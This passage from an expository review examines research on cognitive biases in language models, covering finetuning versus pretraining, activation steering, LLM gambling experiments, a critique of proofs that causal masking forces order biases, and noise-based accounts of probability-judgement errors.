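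|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| By finetuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

Pretraining affected the models' biases more than finetuning did, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low. A score near 0 means that groups overlap, and a score near 1 means that they are clearly separate. A model's base is therefore weak evidence about its biases, and its finetuning data is weaker evidence.

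OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they learned from. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues finetuned the models by training only a small set of added parameters. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned in full, which strengthens their conclusion.

The models hardly showed some of these biases before finetuning. One test measured how much believability affects judgements of valid arguments. OLMo scored 0.04 before its original finetuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most OLMo models still scored below zero and most T5 models still scored above it. Finetuning seems to have brought out a tendency whose direction the base model had already set.

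This complicates the earlier finding that the Llama 3.1 chatbot had a strong yes–no bias while the version trained only to predict text did not. Although the bias appeared after finetuning, pretraining may still have determined its direction.

Errors can have the same origin without sharing an underlying fault. A child may pick up an accent and a fear of dogs from the same parents, and losing one will not affect the other. Similarly, a model could learn 32 separate biases from the same text. To test for a common fault, researchers could train a model out of one bias and see whether it improved on others that the training didn't cover.

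### Looking for biases inside a model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers, meaning a combination that is high when the model behaves one way and low when it behaves another. They can then add or subtract that direction as the model runs, which is called steering. If subtracting one direction reduced several biases without affecting the model's other abilities, those biases would probably share a cause.

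In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They sorted the biases into four families: judgement (including anchoring), information processing (including choosing based on the order in which options are presented), social stereotypes, and response habits (such as picking the first answer to an opinion question).

In Huang and colleagues' first attempt to locate the biases, a simple classifier could tell the activations for biased prompts from those for neutral ones more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers. They concluded that it was only detecting an extra instruction they had put in the neutral prompts. They then rewrote the prompts so that both contained guidance about a mental shortcut, with one encouraging the model to trust it and the other warning against it. The classifier was still right 97.8% of the time on average.

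The new prompts are a better comparison, but their content still differs, so the classifier may have learned to recognise encouragement and warnings, regardless of whether the model then gave a biased answer. For stereotypes in Llama, the classifier worked best at layer 2 of 80, and Huang and colleagues themselves treat high accuracy in early layers as a sign that a classifier is picking up surface wording.

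Steering reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. A direction taken from one family of biases also worked on the others, lowering their scores by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.14 for its own family. On its own, that would look like evidence of a common cause. But Huang and colleagues also steered the models in 100 random directions, and these worked about as well. The results for Llama were:

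| Family of biases | Fall in bias score, learned direction | Fall in bias score, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.121 | 0.111 |
| Information processing | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| Social | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| Response | 0.130 | 0.145 |

None of the differences was statistically significant in either model. Huang and colleagues point to a small overall advantage for the learned directions, but the simplest reading is that almost any disturbance of the right size lowers the score.

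Damage to the model may be part of the reason. In a preliminary experiment, a model steered at a strength of 1 or more correctly answered none of ten questions as easy as naming the capital of France. Its biased answers might disappear at that strength only because it can no longer answer sensibly. Llama kept its abilities under much weaker steering, at a strength of 0.1, but this reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Steering Qwen against judgement biases lowered its scores on 25 other tests by an average of 19 percentage points.

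The same study contains some evidence against a single cause. Telling models to think carefully greatly reduced their preference for the first option but made their judgement biases slightly worse. Even among the judgement biases, one instruction raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events) but lowered it by 21 points on hyperbolic discounting (a strong preference for immediate rewards). If both errors had the same cause, an instruction that reduced one should have reduced the other.

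### A slot machine and two other games

It may be too much to expect one cause to explain four broad families of bias. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower set of errors. Six models started with $100 and could play a slot machine or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the models lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when every bet was $10, compared with 5% to 72% when the models could bet anything from $5 to $100.

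"Addiction" refers only to the pattern of play. Lee and colleagues measured, for example, how much of its remaining money a model bet after a loss. With variable betting, this share rose by 58% after a single loss. With fixed betting it rose by 10%, but only because the fixed $10 bet was a larger share of a smaller balance.

To find out what caused the bankruptcies, they gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one more freedom at a time:

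| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Any stake up to $70, chosen once | 5% |
| Any stake up to $70, chosen again each round | 85% |
| Any stake up to $100, chosen again each round | 80% |

Being able to change the bet after a loss accounted for nearly all the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the model usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed. In a related test, it bet in only 56 of the fixed-stake games, so part of the gap reflects whether it played at all.

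Asking models to set their own target also made them play more recklessly. In a second game, where they chose among losing investments, this raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and models often raised their targets as they played. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing bets and setting goals increase risk in separate ways.

Activations from the two open-weight models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, contained information about how riskily the models were about to play, even after the researchers removed the effects of the balance and the round number. But the combination of internal features that predicted bankruptcy at the slot machine had almost nothing in common with those that predicted it in the investment game and at a roulette-style wheel. A simpler comparison of average activations found a small shared component. So the internal signs of bankruptcy mostly differed between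 the games, even though all three involved gambling.

Lee and colleagues also built a direction by subtracting the activations for low bets from those for high bets. Adding it changed how much both models wagered, more clearly in Gemma. The features that predicted risk did not change the bets in this way, so a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

A direction that controls the size of a model's bets might also make it bet more on games worth playing, so it isn't necessarily a source of irrationality. An evaluator could test the direction's effect on two machines, one that pays out more than it takes in and one that pays out less. If it raised bets equally on both, that would suggest it affects bet size in general rather than causing a fault in reasoning.

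### An argument that some biases are unavoidable

A common cause might be causal masking, the part of most language models' architecture that makes them process text in one direction. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that causal masking makes three biases mathematically inevitable: favouring early information, anchoring, and dependence on order. If the argument is right, training could not completely remove these biases.

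Their proofs use three assumptions:

1. Attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the others, is never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one.
2. No token draws on later tokens.
3. The model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, because if the output depends on position, moving tokens around must sometimes change it. Any system that understands English needs this property, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. The first theorem shows only that some reordering changes the probability of some answer. It does not show that the model favours early information, or that order affects it on questions where order should be irrelevant.

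The theorem relies on the claim that earlier tokens always receive more total attention, which does not follow from the assumptions. For example, consider one layer with three tokens, where the attention from each token sums to 1. The first token can attend only to itself. If the second also attends only to itself, and the third attends only to the second, the three tokens receive 1, 2 and 0, so the second receives more than the first. The claim is true if every token's attention is spread evenly over all the tokens it can attend to, but this is generally not the case in trained models.

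The theorem on anchoring sets a minimum for how much information an answer must carry about the anchor, but Wu and colleagues' estimate of that minimum can exceed the maximum possible. For a typical model, they multiply 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats (a unit of information) to get 3.2 nats, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate. But in an experiment with one high and one low anchor, the anchor itself contains at most ln 2, or about 0.69, nats, and an answer can't carry more information about the anchor than the anchor contains. Attention also doesn't guarantee influence, since a model could take in the anchor at one layer and discard it at a later one.

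Their third theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging over every possible order. Ten items require 3,628,800 runs, but four, as in Tamba's test of position bias, require only 24, which is practical. The theorem doesn't cover a simpler remedy, which is to have software sort the options alphabetically before the model sees them. The order in which the user typed them then can't affect the answer, though the model might still favour options near the start of the alphabet.

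Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, placing an anchor in each of eight positions in a short text. Earlier anchors tended to have more effect, and a smooth declining curve fitted the averages well (R² = 0.89). This pattern fits their theory, but a habit learned in training could also produce it. Other results are harder to explain by architecture alone. In the tests of yes–no answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the option listed *last*. GPT-5.2 was far more sensitive to the position of the right answer in Chinese than in English, although its architecture is the same in both languages.

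Finally, they used the theory to predict how much the position of an anchor would affect people, because people also take in information in sequence. They predicted a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and report 0.52 from an experiment with 289 people. But the averages they give for the two groups are 0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, which implies a difference of about 0.79, well outside the predicted range. Most of the prediction also came from a scaling constant based on earlier human experiments. The part derived from language models is a factor of only about 0.05, so the constant has to be between 7 and 11 to produce the predicted range.

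It is still plausible that reading in one direction makes it easy for a model to acquire order effects. Training would then determine how strong they are and which positions they favor.

### How random noise produces a pattern

The search for a common cause usually assumes that it would be a bad rule or a flaw in design. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a model of human judgement in which the common cause is chance. Suppose a woman estimates how often it rains in her town by recalling past days and counting the wet ones. Her method is sound, but each time she recalls a day there is a probability d that she misreads it, counting a wet day as dry or a dry day as wet. If the true proportion of wet days is P, her average estimate will be

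P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, she estimates a true probability of 0.9 as 0.82 on average, and 0.05 as 0.14. Her estimates shift towards 0.5 because, when most days are wet, there are more wet days to misread than dry ones. Although each misreading is random, anyone who knows P and d can predict whether her estimates will be too high or too low on average.

Averaging her estimates would not remove the error, because the average would settle at 0.82. An evaluator who used the formula for dividing error would count the gap of 0.08 as statistical bias. If each estimate drew on 100 remembered days, the squared statistical bias would be 0.0064 and the variance about 0.0015, for an error-incoherence of 0.19. The evaluator could conclude from this that the fault is mostly consistent, even though the only thing wrong is random misreading.

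Combining several estimates can reveal where the lean comes from. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In Costello and Watts's model, noise adds the same d to each of the four estimates. Two of them are added and two subtracted, so the noise cancels and the total still averages zero. It does not cancel in

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0

Here two estimates are added and only one is subtracted, so the result averages d, or 0.1 in the example. The value of d alone therefore predicts which rules a person's estimates will follow on average, which they will break, and by how much.

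A faulty rule can pass one of these checks but fail another. Suppose someone judges both "A and B" and "A or B" by averaging the two separate probabilities, as people seemed to do with the Republican lawyer. The first total would still be zero, but the second would be 0.5, far more than modest noise could produce.

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested whether language models' probability judgements follow the rules of probability. The models often broke the rules, in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. When they were asked for the same probability repeatedly, their answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near its ends, as people's do. Estimates based on a small sample of cases should show this pattern, because the proportion of cases in which an event occurs varies most from sample to sample when the event is about as likely as not.

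Zhu and Griffiths explain their results by comparing language models to a *Bayesian sampler*, a reasoner that considers only a few cases and then adjusts for having seen so few. For example, it might recall eight days accurately and add one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day before working out the proportion. Its average estimate would be

(8P + 1) / 10 = 0.8P + 0.1

Misreading produces exactly this result when d = 0.1. An average estimate of 0.82 for a probability of 0.9 could therefore come from random mistakes, sensible caution about a small sample, or a faulty rule that happens to give the same figure.

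Errors that consistently lean in one direction can still come from random noise. Noise can even be the common cause of errors that look unrelated, such as overestimating rare dangers and giving probabilities that don't add up. Someone who makes all these errors would be systematically irrational, but her rules of reasoning could be sound.

Noise of this simple kind cannot explain every error. If all estimates are equally noisy, "A and B" will still get a lower estimate than "A" on average, so noise should reverse their order in fewer than half of comparisons. But GPT-4o committed the conjunction fallacy on at least 90% of Jiang and colleagues' problems that added a fitting detail, so something else must have led it to judge the longer description more likely.

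For errors that noise could explain, an evaluator could try to reduce the noise without changing the model's rules for combining probabilities, perhaps by having the model list the cases it is counting and check each one. If that cut the rate of misreading from 0.1 to 0.05, the average estimate for a probability of 0.9 should rise from 0.82 to 0.86, and the total in the second equation should fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Errors caused by a faulty rule would persist however carefully the model counted.
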